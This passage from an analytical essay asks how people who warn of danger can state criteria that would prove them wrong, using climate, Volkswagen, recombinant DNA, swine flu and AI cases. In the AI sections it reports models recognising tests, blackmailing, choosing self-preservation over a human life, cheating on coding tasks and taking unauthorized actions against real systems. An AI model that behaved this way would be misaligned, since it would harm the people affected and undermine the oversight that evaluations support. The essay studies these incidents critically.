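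Monckton made the stronger claim that the trend was zero. But he also called his dataset the first to go 17 years without warming, so the others had not. He could choose the starting month as well as the dataset, and short trends are surprisingly sensitive to small changes in dates. Klimazwiebel (2014), a blog on climate science, reported that the trend in the main British dataset was 0.042°C a decade for 1998 to 2012 and 0.074°C for 1999 to 2013. In 2017 the scientists who maintain Monckton's satellite dataset corrected it for drift in the satellites' orbits, which more than doubled its warming since 1998.

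Correcting for El Niño eliminated the small warming trend from 1999 to 2008, but it increased the trend over periods that began with the El Niño of 1997 and 1998. RealClimate (2013), a blog by climate scientists, reported that correcting for both El Niño and the solar cycle left steady warming with no recent slowdown. El Niño accounted for two-thirds of that correction. The 2009 criterion did not include the solar cycle, so a strict judge would have left it out.

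The surface record also had gaps in the Arctic, where warming was fastest. *Global Warming Since 1997 Underestimated by Half* (Rahmstorf, 2013) described new work that filled them. Critics might suspect scientists of revising the data until the pause disappeared, so Risbey, Lewandowsky, Cowtan and their colleagues repeated the tests on the data as they stood at the time. They still found little or no statistical evidence of a pause (*A fluctuation in surface temperature in historical context*, 2018).

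The year 2014 was nominally the warmest on record. The Global Warming Policy Foundation said it tied with 2005 and 2010 within the margin of error, and Net Zero Watch's *2014* counted it as another year of the "standstill", which had by then lasted about 17 years. The next two years each set a new record, and the years from 2015 to 2024 were the ten warmest ever measured.

The critics were right that the models had overestimated recent warming. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reported in 2013 that 111 of 114 model runs had warmed faster than the real world between 1998 and 2012. Santer's group had already found that the models' average trend was roughly 35 to 55% larger than the observed one, partly because the models left out some cooling influences, such as recent volcanic haze. The mismatch was a fair criticism of the forecast rate, but the critics presented it as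 a much larger doubt about the greenhouse effect.

Climate scientists themselves also left out the need to remove the effect of El Niño first in two statements about how long warming could pause. The Global Warming Policy Foundation could quote an email in which Phil Jones, a leading climate scientist, said that the lack of an upward trend had to last 15 years "before we get worried". The UK's Met Office told a journalist that pauses of up to 15 years were not uncommon in its simulations but longer ones were unlikely, according to Skeptical Science's *Misleading Daily Mail Article Pre-Bunked by Nuccitelli et al. (2012)*.

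### Adopting the critics' word

*Seepage* (2015), by the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky and four colleagues, argued that climate scientists had adopted assumptions and language from their opponents without a good scientific reason. Its main example was the word "pause", used to describe recent global warming. More than 40 papers on the pause had appeared by 2014, and the IPCC used the word "hiatus" even though the German government had objected that it was strongly misleading.

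A summary on the website Shaping Tomorrow's World suggests several psychological reasons why opponents may influence scientists. Scientists whom opponents call alarmists may play down a risk to avoid fitting the description. When a minority gets much attention, members of the majority may wrongly think that few people agree with them. And people tend to underestimate how much persuasion affects them, so scientists may absorb an argument they know is false.

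The best evidence from Lewandowsky and colleagues is that scientists reacted unevenly to fast and slow warming. In one dataset, the surface warmed by 0.31°C a decade in the 15 years centred on 1999 and by 0.11°C a decade in those centred on 2005. The long-term rate was 0.17°C a decade, so the fast period was further from it than the slow one. Yet the fast period produced no rush of papers on catastrophic warming. Lewandowsky and colleagues also showed 25 economists the temperature record, labelled as world agricultural output, with a claim that growth had stopped in 1998. About three-quarters called the claim misleading, though just over a third thought the data confirmed it.

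Richard Betts, of the Met Office, disagreed. Lewandowsky's *Voices from the climate community on “seepage”* reports Betts's argument that scientists had studied natural variability for years, and that the rapid warming after 1992 needed no special explanation because the planet was recovering from a volcanic eruption. Lewandowsky replied that the rapid warming lasted until 2007, too long for the eruption to explain, and quoted papers that described the slowdown as a challenge to accepted views. Another scientist, quoted by the Science Media Centre (2018), said researchers should be free to investigate any interesting phenomenon.

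Betts's side has the better argument about the research, because scientists who have said that 15 flat years would be a problem ought to examine the data closely after ten. If they dismiss the slowdown as noise, their criterion was never serious. They also learned more from the research about volcanic haze and how the oceans take up heat, which Lewandowsky and his colleagues accept. Lewandowsky's side is more convincing in its complaint about the word "pause", which implied to the public that warming had stopped when it had only slowed.

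### When a measure becomes a target

A company that faces a test can often change the result itself, whereas the climate critics could change only how people read the temperature record.

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, noticed a version of this problem in 1975. Central banks had found that certain measures of the money supply moved with the rest of the economy, but the relationship broke down when they tried to steer the economy by controlling those measures. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

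A measure is useful when the things that change it also change what people care about. Once people are rewarded for a good score, they look for every way to raise it, including ways that do nothing for the original purpose. Those ways are often easier, so the score becomes less informative as the reward for it grows.

People can exploit a test without breaking the law. European carmakers had to meet carbon dioxide targets in an official laboratory test, and they learned to make full use of the leeway in its rules. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that new cars emitted about 9% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the test in 2001, and that the gap had grown to about 42% by 2015.

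Volkswagen broke the law by programming its diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test. The cars had to meet American limits on nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs. The test followed a fixed pattern on rollers in a laboratory, so the software could detect it from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit.

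In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University who were not looking for fraud drove three diesel cars on ordinary roads to measure their emissions. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. After the results came out in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year before admitting in September 2015 that it had cheated on emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software it used to cheat.

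One of these cars was about as likely to produce a clean laboratory result as a car that really was clean, so regulators had learned almost nothing about the air from years of good results. The limit was sound, but regulators had checked compliance only in a way that the company could predict.

### Tests that an AI can recognise

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect emissions tests, but an AI model may learn to recognize when it is being tested without anyone intending it. The *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned in February 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. A model that behaves well in a test may therefore behave differently outside it.

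Publishing a test can also make it less reliable, even if nobody intends to cheat. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and that text can include the test's questions and answers. A later model may then score well because it has seen the answers, which makes it look more capable than it is. If the test measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests, the model can look safer than it is.

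The damage is greater for good results than for bad ones. Suppose a safe model passes a test 95% of the time, while a dangerous one passes only 20% of the time if it doesn't recognise the test, and 95% of the time if it does. Someone begins by thinking it 30% likely that the model is dangerous:

| How often a dangerous model recognises the test | Estimate after a pass | Estimate after a failure |
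|---|---|---|
| Never | 8% | 87% |
| Half the time | 21% | 78% |
| Always | 30% | 30% |

When a dangerous model recognises half the tests, a warner could reasonably say that a failure would alarm them seriously and a pass would reassure them only slightly. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's rule as long as a pass still lowers their estimate of the danger a little, though it can look like having it both ways. If a model always recognised the test, neither result would be evidence, and the warner would have to stop citing failures too.

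### Keeping part of the test secret

After the Volkswagen scandal, the US Environmental Protection Agency said that it would test cars in new ways and would not tell manufacturers how. The legal limit the cars had to meet remained public. Someone testing an AI can likewise publish the ability being tested and the score that would be reassuring, but withhold the questions. This prevents a model from learning the answers beforehand. It is less useful against a model that recognises tests in general, because even an unfamiliar test may look like a test.

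Hiding the criterion itself is much harder to justify. A warner might say, "I know what would change my mind, but if I told you, the companies would game it." Even if that is true, nobody else could tell whether the warner had a test at all, or had changed it after seeing the results. Popper asked for criteria beforehand to prevent this.

To make a test harder to exploit, a warner could leave it sealed with somebody trustworthy, to be opened on a set date. Scientists once used a similar method. In 1676 Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram, and he gave the solution two years later. His rivals learned nothing in the meantime, but everyone could check afterwards that he had not changed his claim.

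The trick is that a warner can seal ten predictions and open only the one that came true. If each has a 31% chance of success, like the precursor in the earlier example, the chance that at least one of ten independent predictions succeeds is:

1 − 0.69^10 = about 98%

So the warner would also have to announce how many envelopes there are and open all of them. Even then, a sealed criterion doesn't make anyone more accountable until the date arrives. Before that, critics can't point out that the test is poor, and an honest company can't try to meet a standard it can't see.

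### Several measures, and better ones

Several independent measures are harder for a company to game than one. If there are four, and the company has a 30% chance of faking a good result on each, its chance of faking all four is under 1%.

Opponents of a warning gain from having more measures, however, because they need only one that seems to contradict it. If each of four measures has a 5% chance of wrongly contradicting a true warning, there is a 19% chance that at least one will. Monckton had several temperature datasets to watch, and he found his 17 years in one of them. The warner can guard against this by saying in advance how many measures must agree. If at least three of the four have to contradict the warning, the chance of a false refutation falls to about 1 in 2,000. These figures assume independent errors, but the errors are only partly independent in temperature datasets that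 share many of the same thermometers.

Measuring something closer to the cause of the harm also helps. Greenhouse gases warm the planet by trapping heat, and about 90% of the extra heat goes into the oceans. Surface temperature fluctuates because the oceans absorb heat faster in some years than in others. A test of whether the oceans were still gaining heat would therefore have been less sensitive to El Niño and to the choice of starting year, and the oceans kept gaining heat throughout the slowdown.

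Regulators can measure a car's emissions on the road, as Europe began to require in 2017. A company then has to reduce pollution to pass, or find a new way to cheat. The equivalent for AI would be to examine the internal processes that produce a model's behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. Researchers can only partly do this, so people who warn about AI and say they have no cheat-proof test are probably telling the truth. They can still name an imperfect test and say how much weight they would give it.

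### Would silence have been safer?

The 15-year criterion gave critics more authority when they claimed that global warming had stopped, because they could say that climate scientists had set the test themselves. But they did not need it to make the claim. In 2006, three years before anyone published the criterion, the Australian geologist Bob Carter wrote that warming had stopped in 1998.

The published test also helped the scientists reply. Because it specified "zero trends", they could point out that a rise too small to be statistically significant did not meet it. Without a published criterion, the two sides would have argued about what counts as a pause, and the scientists would have seemed to be making up the rules afterwards. The 17-year figure was harder to defend because Santer's group had said how long a record scientists needed but not what they would conclude from a flat one,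 and Monckton supplied a conclusion for them.

The case is therefore a stronger reason to avoid stating bare numbers than to avoid stating criteria. Knight's group stated their conditions across several paragraphs, and their opponents quoted one sentence. They could have put all the conditions into that sentence: "If surface temperatures, after we remove the effect of El Niño, show no upward trend for 15 years, we will conclude that 0.2°C a decade is too high." They could then have added that such a result would be much weaker evidence against human-caused warming itself.

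Determined opponents could still have shortened the sentence, but only by removing words from the middle of a quotation, and anyone who checked the original would have noticed.

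## Who decides whether the test has been met?

Careful wording makes a test harder to misquote, but some person or body, the adjudicator, still has to compare the wording with what happened and announce a result. Climate scientists never named an adjudicator for their figures of 15 and 17 years, so Monckton could announce the result himself.

This leaves a warner in a bad position. Naming a criterion gives opponents something to declare failed, and without an adjudicator the warner's denial sounds like an excuse. Most people can't check the evidence, so what they learn depends on who announces it. In the earlier example, the precursor had an 80% chance of appearing if the hazard was real and a 10% chance if it was not. Suppose somebody now announces that it never appeared:

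| Who makes the announcement | 30% becomes |
|---|---|
| Nobody, because readers can see for themselves | 9% |
| An impartial judge who is right nine times in ten | 12% |
| An opponent who would say so 80% of the time even if the precursor had appeared | 27% |
| The warner, who would admit it only half the time but would never say it falsely | 9% |

An opponent's announcement that a warning has been proved wrong is weak evidence, because the opponent would probably have made it whatever happened. If the person who gave the warning admits it was wrong, that is as good as seeing the evidence, since people who issue warnings have no reason to invent their own failures.

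People may disagree about a result because the wording of the test is unclear, as with the forum commenter's "non-trivial" papers, or because they accept the wording and the facts but disagree about what the facts mean. The judge may also gain from one of the answers. Agreeing beforehand on what the test means and choosing a judge with no stake in the result solve different problems, so a test needs both.

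### What the mice showed

In July 1974, leading biologists published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. One example was putting DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The delay was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found ways to stop the new molecules spreading. This was a stand-down rule, but the letter did not say who would decide when the evaluation was good enough. The following February, scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California decided that most of the work could go ahead with safeguards. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) then wrote detailed rules.

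One fear was that bacteria carrying a virus's genes might settle in someone's gut and infect them or give them cancer. Mark Israel, Hardy Chan, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin tested this at a high-containment laboratory and published the results in *Science* in 1979. They used polyoma, a mouse virus that also causes tumours in newborn hamsters. It suited the test because very little of it is enough to infect a mouse, and an infected mouse makes antibodies that can be detected in its blood.

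The researchers inserted the virus's complete DNA into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply. They put the plasmid into a weakened laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, gave the live bacteria to mice by mouth or injection, and later tested the mice for antibodies. None of the mice became infected. The purified plasmid did not infect mice either, but the viral DNA did once the researchers cut it out, so damage to the DNA could not explain why the other mice had escaped infection.

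Researchers also put viral DNA into lambda, a virus that infects bacteria. A single copy was harmless, but two copies joined end to end could infect mice when injected. Cells can recombine two joined copies to release one complete ring of viral DNA.

Most readers found this reassuring. Live bacteria carrying the plasmid had infected nothing, and even the versions that did cause infection were far less infectious than the virus. Growing viral genes in these bacteria therefore looked safer than the work virologists were already doing. Some scientists who had worried about recombinant DNA had already concluded that their fears were exaggerated, partly because the laboratory strain doesn't survive well in the gut.

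Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon disagreed in *Nature* that December, questioning whether recent experiments had assessed all the risks. They thought readers had given too little attention to the positive results, which showed that viral DNA grown in bacteria could, in some forms, infect an animal.

Nobody disputed which mice had antibodies, but people disagreed about what to compare the results with. Compared with live polyoma, the bacteria were very safe. But many of the genes that scientists wanted to clone could not infect anything on their own, and for those genes any new route into an animal would be an added danger. The experiment also provided little evidence about bacteria that made a harmful protein without releasing a virus, because uninfected mice were about equally likely whether or not that hazard was real.

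Two criteria that sound alike would have led to opposite decisions. "We will relax the rules if this work proves less dangerous than handling the virus" was met, but "We will relax the rules if no recombinant molecule infects a mouse" was not. Scientists could have chosen between them in 1975, before anyone knew which side each would favour.

The judges also had a stake. The NIH paid for much of the research that its rules restricted. Rowe sat on its advisory committee, and in 1979 he co-sponsored a proposal to exempt most work with the laboratory strain. *Dealing With Experts*, in the radical scientists' magazine Science for the People, made the general objection that some researchers' careers depended on exploiting discoveries quickly, so the benefits and risks looked different to them than to most working people.

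This was a reason to have other judges as well, but it did not show that Rowe's group was wrong. Nobody has since traced an epidemic to recombinant DNA in laboratory bacteria. The optimists were right about the outcome, though their experiment alone could not have ruled out every hazard.

### Alien or human?

The polyoma researchers at least agreed on what an infection was. In the dispute over whether today's AI systems have "alien drives", the two sides have no such agreement. Yudkowsky and Soares offer six pieces of evidence, which Barnett and colleagues quote:

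- Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people, schemed, wrote computer worms and left itself messages.
- Several models chose to let a human die to preserve themselves, in a scenario that Anthropic had invented.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT began to flatter its users excessively after an update.
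- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares say the list looks just like what their theory predicts and conflicts sharply with the theory that it is easy to make AIs nice. Barnett and colleagues answer that every item is distinctly human, since Hitler was a person and people also blackmail, cheat and flatter. They read the list as support for a theory of "human drives".

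The two sides compare the alien theory with different rivals. Suppose an AI has a 60% chance of resorting to blackmail in a test if AIs have alien drives, 60% if they have human ones, and 5% if it is easy to make them nice. Blackmail would then favour alien drives over niceness by 12 to 1, but it would be no evidence for alien drives over human ones. Yudkowsky and Soares could be right about the first comparison while Barnett and colleagues are right that the blackmail doesn't show that AIs' drives are alien.

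Barnett and colleagues go further and say that the incidents fit human drives better. That is harder to establish, because chatbots learn from human writing. Even an AI with strange motives would probably express them in familiar ways, so bad behaviour that looks human is weak evidence for either view.

The two sides also disagree about which behaviour counts. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that odd inputs, such as prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, make models behave in ways that look alien. Barnett and colleagues think this shows little, because there is no reason to expect a superintelligence to face hostile inputs. They also stress that the incidents are rare, but neither side had said how rare they would have to be for the behaviour not to count.

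A better-worded test could have settled some of this. The two sides could have agreed to give models and people the same 200 unfamiliar situations, leave out prompts designed to break the model, and have judges review the responses without knowing which came from models. Yudkowsky and Soares might have promised to lower their estimate if the models did serious harm no more often than the people and the judges couldn't tell the models' reasons from the people's. Barnett and colleagues would have had to promise to raise theirs if the models failed either condition.

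Such a test might still miss what matters most, because a very powerful AI that blackmails people for human reasons would also be dangerous. Barnett and colleagues reply that anyone willing to create superintelligent humans should also accept AIs that are morally similar to humans, but whether they should depends on which humans the AIs resemble.

Elsewhere in the essay, Barnett and colleagues make the more useful argument that models became much more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because OpenAI noticed problems and fixed them in later versions. This suggests checking whether serious misbehaviour becomes rarer from one generation to the next on tests that developers haven't trained against, which wouldn't require a definition of "alien". Barnett and colleagues should worry more if it keeps returning in new and worse forms, and Yudkowsky and Soares should worry less if it steadily disappears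 as models become more capable.

### A ban that ends with consensus

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technology, published a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would stay in place until there was a "broad scientific consensus" that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public firmly supported building it. Like the 1974 letter, the statement sets conditions for ending a restriction but doesn't specify who decides whether they have been met.

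"Broad consensus" could mean 60% of experts or 95%, and the experts could be everyone who publishes on AI or only those who study its safety. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, cites a 2023 survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In that survey, 38% saw at least a 10% chance that AI able to outperform people at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. From the same survey, an AI company could say that most experts put the risk below 10%, and a campaigner could say that there is no consensus on safety while more than a third of the field is so worried.

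Public support is easier to measure but also easier to influence. Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the institute's own polling found 64% agreement with its position and 5% support for the status quo. If 64% support is enough to justify a ban, it is unclear whether 64% opposition should be enough to end one, or in which countries. Kokotajlo, who signed the statement, remembered hearing people at OpenAI say that they needed to "sell the public on AGI" or the public would not let them build it. A company would have a strong reason to try to sway public opinion if it expected a poll to decide the matter.

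Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected to the clause about safety. He said he would have kept quiet if the statement had said "never", but he couldn't see how research could continue in practice under a ban that lasted until someone proved safety. This surprised Kokotajlo, who had assumed the authors added the condition to win over people like Ball. Max Tegmark, who leads the institute, replied that people had rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour".

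Tegmark is right that a public statement needn't contain a whole law. But legislators can set an age limit and inspectors can check that it is met, while nobody has an equivalent measurement for a safe superintelligence. Mowshowitz, who also signed the statement, doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level. That is sensible, but someone still has to choose that level and judge whether the risk has fallen to it.

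Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, have drafted a treaty that would ban the largest training runs and put an executive council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. They expect that the halt could last for decades. They give the two governments so much power because no agreement would work without them, not because they would be good judges of AI safety. A government that believed it was ahead might want the ban to end early, while its rival might want it to continue. Having independent scientists advise on the risk while the council decides whether to accept it would at least keep those two judgements separate.

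### A company investigates its own models

For now, AI companies make most of these decisions about their own models. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The model was told it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected it. Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, and said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they thought these were part of the simulation.

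A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a security failure and two alignment problems. By September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident and withdrawn its original explanation. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

Experiments had changed Anthropic's mind. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. Researchers restarted it from points in the record and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased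 way and acted recklessly.

The September verdict is more credible than the July one because it went against the company's interest, as a warner's admission does. Anthropic also found no attempt at concealment and no goals beyond the task, and said the incidents were not a new kind of misalignment. These conclusions may also be true, but they suited the company better, so an outsider has more reason to check them.

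The prospect of an outside check had already helped: Anthropic found the records containing the fourth incident while gathering material for METR, which it had asked to investigate. Anthropic then widened its search from about 141,000 records to 481 million and found nothing else as bad.

A second judge doesn't always settle the matter, though. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions that affected real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published its own report alongside Anthropic's. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagreed about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models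 may have been trained better, or they may have realized more often that they were in a test. Under the generational criterion, the improvement would be good news if it came from better training, but almost no news if it came from recognizing the test.

### Where is the line?

Anthropic also decides when its models have become dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. It has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could do the work of the rare experts a team would need to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached only CB-1. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer makes that decision, according to the summary *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*.

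In November 2026 the company decided that the newer Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some of the evidence. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished their task within 16 hours without the model, and in another 14 of 16 said so. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new or important.

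Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but wanted to know what higher number would have changed it. Without such a number, a series of modest improvements could each seem too small to matter. MCNAIR, reviewing the decision on Mythos 5.1, found that most of it depended on models failing to show strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated advice in exercises with people. These are reasonable things to look for, but somebody has to decide when the failures have become minor. Anthropic could have said beforehand that, for example, two reports scoring 6 or more for feasibility would count as crossing the threshold unless outside experts rejected both.

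Even when a test uses a number, people can disagree about whether it has been met, as a dispute over AI research shows. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just under 2 and a figure above 2 described as plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

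METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use that July was low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, saying that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Mowshowitz agreed, and objected when Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it.

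METR's own estimate was about 1.9, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. If that is a 90% range, the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is a little over 40%. A company that acts only when its best estimate passes 2 would do nothing yet, while one that acts unless it is 90% sure the figure is below 2 would have acted already. An early-warning threshold should follow the second rule, because it is meant to give notice before the danger is certain. A company should choose its rule before it has the estimate. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic made its threshold definitions more specific in the August report itself. More detail is generally welcome, but less so when the company that judges the results adds it after seeing them.

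### What an auditor can decide

Outside auditors could make some of these decisions instead of the companies. How much that would settle depends on what a company asks its auditor to check and what it lets the auditor see and publish.

An auditor of internal controls can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, kept proper records and followed its own rules. Such checks would help with much of what went wrong in 2026, including the faulty internet connection. But a financial auditor who approves a company's accounts isn't saying that its shares are a good investment. Similarly, an AI auditor could confirm that Anthropic had followed its procedure for CB-2 without judging whether the procedure would detect a dangerous model. The auditor would be even less able to say whether Yudkowsky and Soares were wrong. Auditors would need standards that gave them the power to rule on the thresholds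 themselves.

They would also need access and the right to publish. METR's recent work shows how much these can vary even at one company. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. In October, Anthropic agreed to give METR's researchers the sort of access its employees have, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026).

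As METR gained more access, more of what it saw had to be kept secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what kind of evidence was missing, but readers have to trust its judgement on the rest. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible readings and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to put it together, so even full access did not remove the need for interpretation.

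Even so, outside reviewers can change what a company says. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from AI automating research. METR published both its original review and an updated one, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match.

### A panel that both sides choose

A warner and a critic who don't trust each other could name a panel together before the result is known. The sceptics and worried experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's study did something like this when they made their best question depend on a finding by METR "or a similar organization". But the UK institute also fits that description and might disagree with METR. They would have done better to name one judge and a substitute.

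In a study published in *Nature* in 2025, supporters of two rival theories of consciousness agreed on predictions in advance, and laboratories committed to neither theory tested them on 256 people. One theory predicted sustained synchronized activity at the back of the brain while a person looked at an image, but the researchers didn't find it. The other predicted a burst of activity towards the front when the image disappeared, but this was mostly missing. Supporters of both theories continued to defend them after the results came out.

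A panel can establish which predictions failed, but it can't make people agree about how much the failures matter. The warner can help by saying beforehand how much a failure would change their estimate, for example, "If the panel finds that the precursor hasn't appeared, my estimate will fall from 30% to 9%." Sagan could have done this for his prediction about the smoke over Kuwait.

The panel's accuracy also depends on who sits on it. Suppose a neutral expert judges such questions correctly 80% of the time. Three of them, deciding independently by majority, would be right about 90% of the time. If each side instead appoints a loyal supporter and the two choose a neutral chair, the supporters' votes cancel out and the chair decides alone, so the panel is right only 80% of the time. Supporters can still be useful because they make sure the chair hears the best case for each side, and a side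 that helped choose the panel finds it harder to disown the result. A panel with one supporter from each side and three neutral members would keep these benefits and still be right about 90% of the time.

The panel should also be allowed to say that it can't tell, and both sides should agree beforehand what happens if it does. An unclear result should leave the warner's estimate roughly unchanged, and if a precaution is expensive, the panel might need a deadline for reviewing the question again.

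For AI, the hardest condition to meet is access to private information. A panel relying on public documents in August 2026 would have read "not yet by a factor of 2" and might have ruled that the line had not been crossed. It would have needed the private report to learn that the company itself was unsure.

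## What does it cost to sound an alarm that nothing could disprove?

If people warn of a catastrophe without naming a test that could prove them wrong, they don't need a panel to judge the result, and opponents can't game the test or declare that the warning failed it. But some people stop listening to a warning that no evidence could count against, and those who act on it may have no way of knowing when to change course. The US government was in that position in 1976, when it set out to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu.

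### The question nobody answered

In January 1976, flu broke out among army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and one of them died after an overnight hike while ill. Laboratories traced four cases, including his, to a virus that normally infected pigs. Scientists believed that a similar virus had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed about half a million Americans, and people under 50 had no antibodies against it. Blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught the new virus, so it was passing from person to person. But by March, nobody had found it spreading between people anywhere else in the world.

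*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written at the request of the health secretary who inherited the programme, reconstructs what the government did next. On 10 March the Center for Disease Control (CDC) assembled its outside advisers on vaccines, who agreed that a pandemic was possible. Most seem to have privately put the chance between 2 and 20%, but they didn't discuss these numbers, which they regarded as personal judgement rather than science.

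Russell Alexander, of the University of Washington, thought doctors should be slow to put foreign material into 200 million bodies. He asked at what point in the course of the disease and the preparations they should stop getting ready to vaccinate everybody and store the vaccine instead. Harold Schmeck, who was there for the New York Times, recalled that Alexander asked this seriously and that "It was not answered." Alexander spoke so mildly that other members only vaguely remembered him mentioning storage.

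The day before, CDC staff had discussed storing the vaccine and rejected the idea, because a vaccination takes two weeks to work. In that time flu can spread through a city, and airline passengers would carry it across the country. One senior official also worried about blame if people died in a pandemic and the public then learned that the vaccine had been sitting in a refrigerator. But the staff also expected critics to accuse them of crying wolf if no pandemic came.

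David Sencer, CDC's director, then wrote the memorandum on which President Gerald Ford based his decision. It described a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and called the situation "go or no go". Manufacturers needed a quick answer because they had to buy the eggs in which the vaccine grows. The decision to start injecting people could have waited for months, but Sencer presented production and vaccination as one decision with one deadline. Ford announced the programme that month.

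### What Ford could have learned by August

Over the following months, officials watched for the virus abroad, especially in the Southern Hemisphere, where it was winter. Richard Krause had just become head of the government's institute for infectious diseases, and he supported the programme. In *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* (2006), he recalls only scattered reports of cases among farmers in the Midwest.

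This quiet period was evidence, and anyone with a starting number could have used it. Suppose that a coming pandemic had a 70% chance of showing itself somewhere by August, and that no such outbreak would have occurred otherwise:

| Estimate in March | Estimate in August, after no further outbreak |
|---|---|
| 20% | 7% |
| 10% | 3% |
| 2% | 0.6% |
| "Unknown" | "Unknown" |

The 70% is invented, but the last row is close to what Ford had. Sencer and Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, were proud of refusing to put a number on the risk, even for the President. In *Reflections*, the closing chapter of their book, Neustadt and Fineberg conclude that Ford "had no grounds to think about a change". His experts had told him in March that a pandemic was possible, and that was still true in July.

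One of the advisers, Reuel Stallones, explained the reasoning to Neustadt and Fineberg with a table of four boxes, showing the outcomes with and without a pandemic and with and without a vaccination programme. Public health suffered avoidable harm only in the box with a pandemic and no programme. This amounts to setting the cost of the precaution, C, at zero. The threshold C / L is then also zero, so the programme should continue as long as a pandemic is possible.

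But the alarm did some harm. Vaccinations began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million civilians, twice as many as in any earlier flu season. The pandemic did not come, but the programme's surveillance linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can paralyse and occasionally kill people. The government suspended vaccination on 16 December and never restarted it on that scale.

### Was Ford wrong to go ahead?

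Sencer objected that officials had reconsidered the programme three times: in June after the first vaccine trials, in July before Ford pressed Congress for a law on liability, and in December. *Reflections* accepts that the December review was perhaps a real reconsideration, but not the other two. The plan assumed, among other things, that one dose would be enough, that the states could deliver it and that a stockpile would be useless. Nobody had set out these assumptions in March, so officials had no list to check at the later meetings.

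In 2006 Sencer and Donald Millar, who had run the programme at CDC, published their defence in *Emerging Infectious Diseases*. They argued that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. They wrote that if swine flu had spread, the vaccine's benefit would have far outweighed the small risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome.

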